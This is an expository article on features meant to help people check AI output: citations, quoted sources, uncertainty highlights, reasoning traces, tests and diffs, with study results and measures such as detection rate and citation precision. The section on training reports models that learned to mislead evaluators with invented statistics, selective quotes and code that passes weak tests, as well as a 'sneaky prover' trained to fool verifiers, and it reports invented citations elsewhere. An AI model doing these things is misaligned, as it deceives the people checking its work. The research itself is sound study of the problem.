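# Citations, highlights, worked reasoning, tests and diffs as aids to checking AI output

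## What checking AI output involves, and the features built to help

Checking aids are features added to AI output to help a person judge more quickly whether it is right. Chatbots put source links beside their claims. Some tools quote the passage behind a claim or colour the words most likely to be wrong, many models show worked steps along with the answer, and coding agents provide tests and a diff that marks what they changed. Any of these aids can help a reader tell right output from wrong, but it can also make all output look better supported, so that the reader accepts more of it, right or wrong. Most experiments that try to separate these two effects date from 2025 and 2026, and many are small.

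A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is a likely continuation of the text before it. Training makes true continuations likely in a great many cases, and web search or a calculator helps further, but nothing in the process guarantees that a finished sentence is true, so the output needs checking. An interviewee in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) called the systems "plausibility engines". Wrong figures appear in the same fluent prose as right ones. *Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft Research paper, adds that someone reviewing a colleague's summary has some idea of the colleague's intentions and usual mistakes, but has no such guide to a machine's errors.

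The time and effort a person spends deciding whether AI output is right is its verification cost, which can far exceed the cost of producing the output. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), an AI agent spent about 18 US cents fact-checking a misinformation article that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written for 1.4 cents. Across all the models, web searches made up roughly two-thirds of the cost of checking. Workers who received poor AI-made work from colleagues needed almost two hours to sort out each instance, according to a survey by BetterUp Labs and Stanford reported in the University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*. Checking takes effort even when people work with AI successfully. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), an account of a mathematical counterexample found with AI, concludes that the models mostly shifted human effort from generating arguments to verifying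 them.

*Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an essay by Georgia Tech cognitive engineer Karen Feigh that the Kansas Press Association republished, explains part of why checking is difficult. People writing a report know roughly when they have finished, but people checking one have no obvious point at which to stop, because they don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. Feigh compares this with airport screening, where inspectors miss rare threats more often than common ones. If the comparison holds, the remaining mistakes become harder to catch as models improve.

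### The four steps of a check

In *AI chatbots discourage error checking*, the usability consultancy Nielsen Norman Group lists six tasks for someone editing AI text, from reading the whole output to rereading it after a correction. Four steps are enough for comparing the aids: find the doubtful part, find the relevant evidence, compare the two, and decide whether to accept it.

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers go through these steps with chatbots, on tasks from their own work. Doubt usually began when an answer clashed with something the person already knew, but it could also start from wording that did not sound like the paper's authors, or from a list in which the model had merged two items. Finding evidence often meant leaving the chatbot for Google Scholar or a library. One participant who asked the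 chatbot for sources three times received invented references in neat academic format. Comparing was laborious. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory", found nothing, and reached the passage only after deleting "theory" and searching again. In the last step, people weighed effort against stakes. Six noticed inaccuracies and accepted them without looking further, in one case because the error, GPT-4 instead of GPT-4V, made no difference to the task.

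### Six features on one small report

Suppose a town's library service gives an AI system a spreadsheet of monthly visits and the council's 40-page annual review, and asks for a short report. The system writes and runs a script to add up the visits, then puts this sentence in the report: "Visits rose 20% in 2025, from 50,000 to 60,000." The report is correct except for this sentence. The true total for 2025 is 54,000, a rise of 8%. Somebody had pasted the June row into the spreadsheet twice, so the script counted June's 6,000 visits twice.

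A citation, or source link, points from a claim to a document, which shortens the second step, finding the evidence. In the library report, a link might open the annual review, but the reader would still have to find the right page among 40. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, separates such links from wording that only hints at evidence. A phrase like "according to official figures" gives the reader nothing to open, and asking the chatbot to confirm a claim only sends the question back to the system that made it. Some links lead to documents the model drew on while writing, and others come from a search the product ran afterwards. Google warned on a 2024 help page about checking Gemini's answers that the link shown was not necessarily what the chatbot had used.

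Provenance links go further by connecting a statement to the exact passage it supposedly rests on, and many products print that passage next to the statement. *Citations*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, describes a setting that makes its Claude models return the passages supporting each claim about a document. The reader then has much less searching to do and can quickly compare the claim with the source. If the report displayed the review's sentence, "The service recorded 54,000 visits in 2025", beside the figure of 60,000, the reader could see the mismatch in a few seconds. Quotations help less when no single sentence states the figure. If the quoted passage were a block of monthly rows, the reader would still have to add them up, and a quotation that confirms the 50,000 for 2024 would not help check the figure for 2025.

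Uncertainty highlights help with the first step by marking the parts of the output that an automatic method rates as more likely to be wrong. The method may use the probabilities that the model assigned to its own tokens, sample several answers and look for disagreement, or run a separate search. Gemini's "double-check" button, as the 2024 help page described it, ran a search and coloured a statement green where Google Search found similar content and orange where it found different content or none. Orange on "60,000" would take the librarian straight to the error. A method based on disagreement might well leave the number unmarked, because every run that adds up the same faulty spreadsheet gives the same wrong total. Highlights also help only if people use them. Two of the 16 researchers whom Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed worked with Gemini, and neither used the button.

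Worked reasoning gives the reader an account of how the answer came about. It may be a reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer, or a post-hoc explanation, which the model writes once the answer is fixed. Either can help with the first step by splitting one large claim into several small ones, one of which may look odd. It can also help with the third, since small claims are easier to compare with the evidence. For the library, the reasoning might be that the 2025 column adds up to 60,000 and 60,000 divided by 50,000 is 1.2, so visits rose 20%. The division is correct, so checking it reveals nothing wrong. Only a trace that mentioned thirteen monthly rows would expose the mistake, and a tidy derivation from a bad input may make the result more convincing.

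Tests let a computer do the comparison. A test is code that runs other code and checks the result, usually with an assertion, a line that states a condition the program must meet and fails if the program does not meet it. AI systems can write tests along with the program. An assertion that each year has exactly twelve monthly rows would have stopped the library script before it produced a total, but an assertion that the total is greater than zero would have passed. The reader therefore has to judge whether the conditions are the right ones. Matthias Fahn and Jin Li of the University of Hong Kong describe software teams that put their checking effort into specifications, constraints and tests because line-by-line review cannot keep pace with AI-written code.

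A diff shows what changed between two versions of a file or text, typically with the old lines in red and the new ones in green. An ordinary program computes it from the two versions, so it does not depend on the model's account of its edits. If the librarian spots the error and asks for a correction, the diff shows a new line in the script that drops repeated rows, and in the report 60,000 changed to 54,000 and 20% to 8%. If the system had also rewritten a sentence about opening hours, that would appear too. The diff shortens the first step by confining the search to the lines that changed. It does not show whether the new lines are right, and a diff of an unrelated edit would not have included the wrong total.

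Each of these features gives the reader more to look at. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking AI answers in food science, cautions that verification support added without care may shift the burden to users. The tool starts with an overview and opens the details only where doubt arises. It is still unclear whether this reduces the effort of checking or just moves it elsewhere.

### How studies measure whether an aid works

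To score a checker, experimenters must know which outputs are wrong, so they use questions with established answers or plant mistakes (seeded errors). Participants then judge each output, some with the aid and some without. The simplest measure is checking time per item. Self-reported trust is a questionnaire rating of how much participants feel they can rely on the system. The remaining measures count decisions, and an example shows how they differ.

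Two readers check the same 100 answers, of which 70 are right and 30 wrong. Reader A accepts all 70 right answers and rejects 15 of the wrong ones. Reader B accepts 55 of the right answers and rejects all 30 wrong ones.

| Measure | Definition | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all answers judged correctly | 85% | 85% |
| Acceptance rate | share of all answers accepted, right or wrong | 85% | 55% |
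| Correct-acceptance rate | share of right answers accepted | 100% | 79% |
| Detection rate | share of wrong answers rejected | 50% | 100% |

The two readers are equally accurate, but A accepts 15 wrong answers and B accepts none. Accepting a wrong answer is called overreliance, and A does it half the time. B rejects 15 good answers, which somebody must now redo or check again. B is the better checker if missing an error does more harm than rejecting a good answer, as it would for drug doses and might not for a first list of ideas.

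The tie comes from simple arithmetic. If *s* is the share of answers that are right, then

accuracy = *s* × correct-acceptance rate + (1 − *s*) × detection rate.

For A this is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5, and for B it is 0.7 × 0.79 + 0.3 × 1; both come to 0.85. As models improve, *s* rises and the detection rate counts for less. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model is right 90% of the time, a person who accepts everything unread scores 90%. Someone who caught every error but rejected one right answer in eight would score slightly lower. The paper's own measure gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. It also gives equal weight to cases a rater would have judged correctly without the model's justification and cases the rater would have got wrong, so an aid gets no credit just because the answers were easy to judge.

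Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a pattern close to reader A's in judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. In one condition, a model split each question into parts and filled in those it was confident about. Group accuracy rose from 62.5% without help to 64.5%, but on the questions the model got wrong when it answered alone, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The model was right on about 63% of the questions, and an 11.5-point gain on those outweighed the loss on the rest. When the help was instead three candidate answers with short rationales, overall accuracy barely changed (61.7%), and accuracy on the questions the model got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Shi and colleagues treat these as observational comparisons, so the help may not account for all of either drop.

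Acceptance rates are also hard to interpret by themselves. Epoch AI's survey report *One in five workers delegate work to AI* found that workers use 66% of AI outputs as produced or with only minor revisions, which could reflect good output or lax checking. Trust ratings have a similar weakness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of people deciding with AI advice, warns that users can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. Low trust does not guarantee care either. Nine of the 16 researchers in the think-aloud study said they did not trust language models but used them anyway because they were useful. A study that reports only overall accuracy, or only trust, therefore cannot show whether an aid helps people catch errors. It needs to report the detection rate and the correct-acceptance rate separately, and compare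 both with the rates for people who worked without the aid.

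## When an aid lets a reader check, and when it only persuades

Researchers were testing whether explanations improve decisions made with AI advice well before chatbots became common. Explanations improved decisions in some experiments, made no difference in many, and led people to accept more wrong advice in others. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that the results depended on whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer.

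### The verifiability argument

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves the joint decisions of a person and an AI only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Most explanations do not let the person do this, so they conclude that most fail to improve joint decisions. They set a demanding standard for improvement, called complementary performance, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone.

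They illustrate the first premise with two highlighted texts. In one, an AI asked for Albert Einstein's birthplace answers Ulm and highlights the sentence in a biography that names the city. A reader who trusts the biography needs nothing more. In the other, an AI asked whether a film review is positive wrongly says yes. The review opens by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. Highlights on the praise would be accurate, but they couldn't show whether the review is positive, because that depends on the whole text. The reader has to read all of it, which was the original task. In the library example, the council's sentence giving 54,000 visits works like the sentence about Ulm.

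Mazes are Fok and Weld's model case. Finding a way through a large maze can take an exhaustive search, but checking a proposed path only requires following it to see whether it crosses a wall. A path that crosses a wall is wrong, but it does not prove that the maze has no legal path. A small change to the question can also remove the benefit of seeing a path. If the task were to pick the nearest of three exits, a path to one would not show which exit is nearest, and Fok and Weld conjecture that people would need to see the shortest path to each.

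The evidence for the first premise is a table of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in only three of the other 24 tasks. In those three, they also did better when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence score, so the explanation may have added nothing.

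The fit is close, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves after the results were published, and they could have classified some differently. They classed written rationales for logical-reasoning questions as not allowing verification, although a careful reader can test a logical argument step by step. Complementary performance is also a demanding standard for a checking aid, because a reader who catches more errors can still score below a highly accurate model by rejecting a few right answers. An aid that doesn't meet this standard may therefore still help readers catch errors.

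The word "only" in the first premise is also too strong, as Fok and Weld partly concede. An explanation can expose a bad answer without verifying a good one, for instance when a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark on the scan outside the lung. They think this rarely helps, because a model is often wrong for a credible reason, as with the film review, and can also be right for a bad reason. A reader who spots the bad reason may reject a right answer or have to solve the problem from scratch.

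The second premise fits the experiments of that period better than it fits current products. Most of the explanations in the table showed which inputs most influenced a prediction, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. No passage or calculation could have verified such a prediction at the time. Quotations and tests, by contrast, are meant to point to evidence, which readers seem to value. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) overwhelmingly named the underlying evidence as their most useful source of information, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. People who reported relying heavily on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who relied on it less were more likely to use the evidence. These ratings of usefulness do not show that the evidence helped anyone catch an error.

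By this argument, faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the answer, matters little for a single decision. The weights of a large linear model are a perfectly faithful account of its prediction, but nobody could use them to check it. A justification the system wrote afterwards may be unfaithful and still let the reader confirm the answer.

### When checking costs less than thinking

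An explanation that lets a reader check an AI's answer helps only if the reader uses it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people choose strategically, though not always consciously, between accepting the AI's answer and engaging with the task, either by solving it or by checking the answer. Engaging takes effort but gives a better chance of being right. An explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than solving the task, and should change nothing when the two take about the same effort. The paper suggests that many earlier experiments were of the second kind. For example, reading a rationale for a comprehension question takes about as much effort as answering the question.

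To test this, they ran five experiments in which 731 online participants judged which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right exactly 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilots. In some conditions the interface also showed the AI's path. When the suggestion was wrong, the path always went through a wall.

The first experiment (340 people) compared the bare suggestion with the suggestion plus a highlighted path. In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 cells, the path made no detectable difference to overreliance. In 50 by 50 mazes it reduced overreliance, and overall accuracy also rose, so participants had not just begun to reject everything. In the second experiment, some participants got the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. Participants could have checked the suggestion by tracing these directions,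 but overreliance was higher than with highlights in both the medium and the large mazes, and no different from overreliance with the bare suggestion.

A third, exploratory experiment made the errors more obvious by turning the highlighted path blue after it crossed a wall. Average overreliance fell to 0%, though only 15 people saw this version. In the fourth (114 people), participants overrelied less when a correct maze earned 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last (76 people), participants could give up part of their pay to get the AI's explanation. They gave up more for highlights in the medium mazes than in the easy ones, and more for highlights than for written directions.

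These results support the cost-benefit account where its conditions hold, but mazes suit it unusually well. Every wrong suggestion came with a visible error, whereas a real AI system can attach a plausible quotation to a false claim. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also begun two studies with questions about Wikipedia text, which are closer to ordinary chatbot use. The interface highlighted the answer in a text of either one or five paragraphs. The expected effect did not appear to be large, so they stopped early and did not report the values. They explain that five paragraphs are easy to skim, so the highlights saved little effort. This fits the account, but it also suggests that highlighting a passage may help little when the source is short.

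### The persuasion account and how to test it

According to a rival account, a fluent justification or an official-looking source makes people readier to accept an answer, whatever the justification or source contains. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a 1978 psychology experiment in which people were more likely to let someone use a photocopier when the request came with an empty reason ("because I have to make copies"). *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), which summarises that line of work, adds that people accepted uninformative reasons for small inconveniences but considered the content when something prompted them to. In a 2019 experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues also cite, empty explanations raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones.

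Written explanations from AI seem especially prone to persuading readers without helping them check. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies which found that people given long textual explanations tend to believe plausible ones without closely examining their accuracy or logic. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants saw an AI prediction alone or with one of several styles of explanation. They relied more on right predictions than on wrong ones, most clearly when they saw the prediction alone. Explanations increased reliance, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and accuracy did not change meaningfully. The most persuasive style also made people much slower. This analysis was exploratory, but it shows that an explanation can add to checking time while making errors harder to catch.

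The evidence is mixed. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking and found that explanations drew attention away from the shift plan that the advice was about. The paper interprets this as participants reading the explanation instead of checking the plan. Yet participants accepted no more advice with explanations than without them, and were no more confident, which we would not expect if the explanations had simply persuaded them.

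Both accounts are consistent with people often failing to check. The cost-benefit account predicts that an aid nobody examines has no effect on acceptance, while the persuasion account predicts that it raises acceptance. An experiment with a placebo condition can distinguish the two accounts. One group gets the real aid, another gets no aid, and a third gets something that looks like the aid but lacks its useful content, such as a source link to an irrelevant page or a "because" clause that repeats the answer. The experimenters then report separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. The figures below are invented and assume that 70% of the answers are right.

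| Group | Correct-acceptance rate | Detection rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 80% | 50% | 71% |
| Placebo | 90% | 35% | 73.5% |
| Real aid | 90% | 60% | 81% |

The placebo group catches fewer errors than the group with no aid but is slightly more accurate. The table also shows that both accounts can be partly true of one aid. The aid's look lowers detection by 15 points, and its content raises it by 25. The aid's row would match the placebo's if the aid only persuaded, and the placebo group would match the group with no aid if the aid's look had no effect.

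In the maze experiments, people seem to have made little use of the written directions, so the directions were close to a placebo. People overrelied on the AI no more with them than with a suggestion alone, which counts against the view that explanations persuade people even when they don't help them check. But a list of turns doesn't look authoritative, and the result may be different for fluent prose or source links. Even random citations have raised readers' trust.

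### What training rewards

If people favour answers for looking well supported, training on their approval may produce more answers that look that way. Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare outputs and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Training then pushes the chatbot towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

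*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared two small models, one for reading questions and one for programming, before and after RLHF. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long story was right, with the story and the model's argument in front of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs, although correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2% in two versions of the reading task. In programming it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, even though evaluators spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests.

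In effect, the trained models produced fake checking aids. Some of their arguments contained invented statistics, and others quoted selectively from the story. Their wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. The trained models' programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. Training had encouraged this by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

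Later work has cast doubt on how much of this is due to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found from the code that the training had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the reading questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model did not see the story at all, so it could not verify anything and had little to reward except how convincing an argument sounded. When they supplied full stories, moved to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the gap between reward and correctness disappeared. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. The finding that the original evaluators missed more errors still stands for those models, but it no longer shows what standard training does.

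Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for a similar effect in released models. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for the goal while doing worse on the goal itself. The study put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve open-weight models from different stages of training. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate of invented ones in post-trained models (those trained further after basic text prediction, including with RLHF), but not in base models. The difference between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points. A simple preference model that saw only surface features of citations, not whether the sources existed, preferred the post-trained output 86% of the time because it contained more citations. But invented citations were not concentrated on the questions where Naboulsi had predicted the incentive to invent them would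 be greatest, and the rise could be explained by models simply following the request. Naboulsi's answer to the title question is "possibly, but not proven".

Training can also make output easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained models on grade-school maths problems. A model rewarded only for correct final answers became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. To counter this, the researchers added a much smaller model, the verifier. In each round, the verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and then the large model, the prover, learned to play two roles. It was rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when playing a helpful prover, and with wrong ones when playing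 a sneaky prover. The next verifier also trained on the sneaky solutions.

Formally, the goal has two parts. Completeness requires that the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and that the verifier accepts them. Soundness requires that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover trained to fool it. A human checker would have to accept every correct solution and catch every wrong one, including solutions written to deceive. Real models only approximate these requirements.

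Kirchner and colleagues then gave solutions to 75 people, who had 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. Over the training rounds, people judged the helpful prover's work faster and more accurately, until its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and far more often right. The prover was still less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone, a loss the paper calls a legibility tax. People became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds, according to a pilot with ten judges that the paper describes as potentially flawed. The method also needs problems with known answers and a verifier of suitable size. A very small verifier made training unstable, and one as large as the prover left solutions accurate but hard to read.

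*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) splits the work between two models, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. The solver is trained only to be correct, and the translator turns its solution into a form the verifier can check. The paper reports stable training without a legibility tax. The translator's text is a post-hoc explanation by design, so it may leave out how the solver found the answer. By Fok and Weld's reasoning, that matters little if a reader can use the text to tell whether the answer is right.

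## Citations and source links

Source links usually appear as small numbers or site names. They can lead to pages that don't support the sentence beside them, and how often this happens depends partly on how the system chose the link.

### How a citation gets into an answer

Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on generating text with evidence attached. The methods differ mainly in when the evidence arrives. In 58% of those that draw on outside evidence, the system searches before it writes, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). With citations added, it works roughly like this:

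1. The system turns the user's question into a search and collects pages or extracts that look relevant.
2. It puts the extracts into the model's prompt beside the question, typically with a number for each.
3. It instructs the model to answer from the extracts and to put the matching number after each statement.
4. The interface turns each number into a link.

*Search Engines in the AI Era* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes answer engines such as Perplexity and Bing Copilot, which respond to a search with a written answer instead of a list of pages. The weak step is writing the answer, because the model generates the citation numbers along with the words, one token at a time, and nothing forces a number to match the extract that supports the sentence. The model may also write something it learned in training and put the number of a retrieved page beside it. One expert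 in the study found a statement that was true but did not seem to be in the cited source.

A few methods (4%) let the model decide to search for more evidence partway through writing. Deep research agents take this further by searching and reading over many rounds before producing a long report.

In another 18%, the model writes the answer first and the system then looks for pages that match each claim. These citations can still help a reader check the answer, but searching for a finished sentence tends to return pages on the same subject whether or not they support it. A search for "Visits rose 20% in 2025" could well return the council's review, and the system would then cite the review for a claim it contradicts. In most of the remaining methods, the user supplies the documents.

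A model can also write a reference from memory, without searching. It predicts the author, title and year as it would any other text, so the paper may not exist. Readers usually can't tell from a citation number which of these methods produced it.

Even when a citation is correct, the reader may have to search a lot of text to find the supporting passage. In 43% of the papers Schreieder and colleagues surveyed, the system cited whole documents, and in 40% it cited paragraphs. Citations to single sentences, which the next section covers, appeared in 12%.

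### Citation recall and precision

Two measures describe how well citations support an answer. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement beside them:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ all statements

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

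Suppose an AI system answers a question about the town's libraries in five sentences, with six citations.

| Sentence | Citations | What a reader finds |
|---|---|---|
| The service recorded 54,000 visits in 2025. | Annual review; local newspaper | Both give the figure |
| That was 8% more than in 2024. | Annual review; national survey | The review gives both totals; the survey does not cover the town |
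| The Mill Road branch opened in March and is now the busiest. | Local newspaper | The article covers the opening but not how busy the branch is |
| The service employs 22 people. | None | Nothing to open |
| E-book loans doubled. | Council web page | The page does not open |

The citations fully support two of the five sentences, so recall is 40%. Three of the six citations support their sentence, so precision is 50%. An auditor who gave credit for partial support would also count the newspaper article on the Mill Road branch, which would raise precision to 67%. Precision figures from two audits can therefore differ because one counts partial support and the other doesn't.

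Recall limits how much of the answer a reader can confirm through the links, and precision is the chance that a link is worth opening. A system can improve one without improving the other. Deleting the three citations that failed would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 40%. Citing every retrieved page after every sentence would probably raise recall and lower precision.

Neither measure shows whether the answer is true. The sentence about staff lowers recall even if the service does employ 22 people. If the newspaper had misprinted a figure, an answer that copied the misprint and cited the article would score perfectly on both.

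*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), an early audit of AI search engines, used human raters to measure citation precision and citation recall. Precision is the share of citations that support the statements they are attached to, and recall is the share of statements that are fully supported by citations. Precision averaged 74.5% across the search engines and ranged from 63.6% to 89.5%. Bing Chat's citations fully supported 58.7% of its statements. Those products have since changed or disappeared, but later audits have used similar measures.

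*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) automates citation checking with two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid marks which sources the system cited for each statement, and the other marks which sources actually support it. Precision is the share of marks in the citation grid that also appear in the support grid. Comparing the grids also reveals statements for which the system had a supporting source but cited a different one.

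### Four ways a citation can fail

A citation can point to a source that never existed, a page that has gone offline, a real source that doesn't contain the claim, or one that supports only part of it. All four look like good citations to a reader who doesn't click the link. Some of these problems take much more work to notice than others, even after clicking.

Invented and dead links are the easiest to notice because neither opens. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten models and agents from 2024 and 2025 produced for 100 research questions. They looked up each failed link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classed it as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links failed to open, and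 3% to 13% were apparently invented. The archive is incomplete, so a real page that it never copied counts as invented. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but this error would push them up.

Research agents invented 10.7% of their links overall, against 4.8% for models that ran a simple web search. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent gave 113 links per question and invented 13.3% of them. OpenAI's agent gave 41 and invented 3.5%, a lower rate than the typical search model's, and most of its failed links were real pages that had gone offline. The overall rate for agents is mostly due to Google's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of their links.

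Rao and colleagues also asked three newer models expert-written questions from 32 fields. Among 168,021 links, the share that failed to open was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three did poorly in healthcare, where 17.4% of Claude's links failed.

Software can remove most of these failures before a reader sees them. When Rao and colleagues gave the same three models a small link-testing program and let them correct their own answers, the share of links that failed fell below 1% for each, including a drop from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. The program could not classify 10–20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the program but kept proposing links that the program had already rejected. Because the program tests only whether a page opens, an answer that passes may still cite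 pages that don't support it, and a reader has to read those pages to find out.

That failure can be common even where invented sources are rare. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, audited 4,863 citations that AI agents attached to answers about unsolved biomedical questions. The agents could search PubMed and other databases, and only 0.7% of their citations failed to lead to a real paper. Of the rest, 15.9% led to a paper that did not support the claim. In one case, an agent reported that vaccine efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91%. The figure was roughly correct and the agent named the right trial, but the identifier beside it belonged to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. Jeong contrasts the low rate of invention with a study of AI mathematical writing in which almost 54% of references were fabricated.

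Jeong's estimate came from an AI judge, and a judge from another model family put the rate at 10.6%. Jeong left comparison with medical experts to later work, so the true rate could lie outside the range between these two estimates. Jeong also hypothesizes that citing the wrong paper may be more dangerous than citing an invented one, because the link works.

Partial support takes the most effort to notice, because the reader finds much of what the sentence led them to expect. *ReportBench* (2025), a test of research agents on academic surveys, includes an example from OpenAI's agent in which the cited paper did describe the method, but the agent credited it to Kulkarni, who was not one of the paper's authors. Selective use of a source is a subtler form of partial support. Of the 21 experts who tried answer engines for *Search Engines in the AI Era*, 19 complained that the systems picked out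 the parts of a source that suited the question. In one case a source gave arguments for and against and the answer used only one side, though each sentence in such an answer could pass a test of precision.

Audits of whole answers have found very different rates of unsupported claims. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that nearly one in nine claims was unsupported in the summaries Google shows above its search results. *DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, tested answer engines and research agents on expert and debate questions and found citation accuracy, which is close to precision, of between 40% and 80%. Of the statements from You.com's research agent, 74.6% were not supported by any listed source, compared with 97.5% for Perplexity's.

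The gap between one in nine and 97.5% is too wide to reflect the products alone. The questions differed, and DeepTRACE relied on an AI judge whose verdicts correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62). Its software also could not read about 15% of the cited pages, and it may have counted statements that rested on those pages as unsupported. It is safe to conclude only that products released in 2025 and 2026 still attached many citations that did not support the text. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) similarly found that all eight AI search engines it compared were bad at citing news.

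A long list of sources does not show that an answer is well supported. The answer engines studied in *Search Engines in the AI Era* displayed an average of 4.3 sources per answer and cited 3.0 of them. Perplexity always displayed five and cited about half. Some lists repeated the same content under different numbers.

A citation can fully support a sentence and still come from a poor source. Recall and precision do not measure source quality. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of Google's health summaries, cites emerging evidence that the summaries may draw on lower-quality sources than ordinary search results do. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that the cited sources were credible but that Google chose them independently of its search ranking.

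### Random citations and trust

Link audits show what a careful reader would find. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how citations affect ordinary readers, with one condition very close to a placebo.

In March 2024, 303 online participants each typed ten questions of their own into a website. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the site cut them to three sentences. For some participants, the site then searched Google for the finished answer and attached the top result or the top five as citations. The others saw no citations. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the site replaced the real links with links from other participants' questions. Each citation was a number that showed its web address only when the participant moved the mouse over it. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

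Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for demographics, Ding and colleagues estimated that citations raised trust by 0.39 points, about a sixth of the ratings' standard deviation, and that random links lowered it by 0.27. Random citations therefore still raised trust by about 0.13 points compared with none.

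Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random. That conclusion fits the persuasion account, but the evidence for it is weak. They compared random citations directly with no citations only for answers where participants had checked the links, and found no significant difference (7.55 against 7.73). They also treated the 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

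Even the lower ratings for answers with random links are hard to explain. A random citation looked exactly like a relevant one until somebody hovered over it, and participants hovered on only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, about 10%. For hovering alone to lower the average by 0.27 points, it would have had to lower the rating of each checked answer by nearly three points, and those ratings were nowhere near that low. Some of the gap may reflect chance differences between the groups.

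People who hovered over the links tended to trust the answer less, but they may have hovered because they already doubted it. Checking a random link did not lower people's trust in the answers that followed.

The experiment did not measure whether citations helped people recognise wrong answers, because participants asked whatever they liked and nobody scored the replies as right or wrong. Ding and colleagues report timing only for the whole session, a median of 17 minutes, which doesn't show whether citations slowed people down.

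### Real sources and wrong answers

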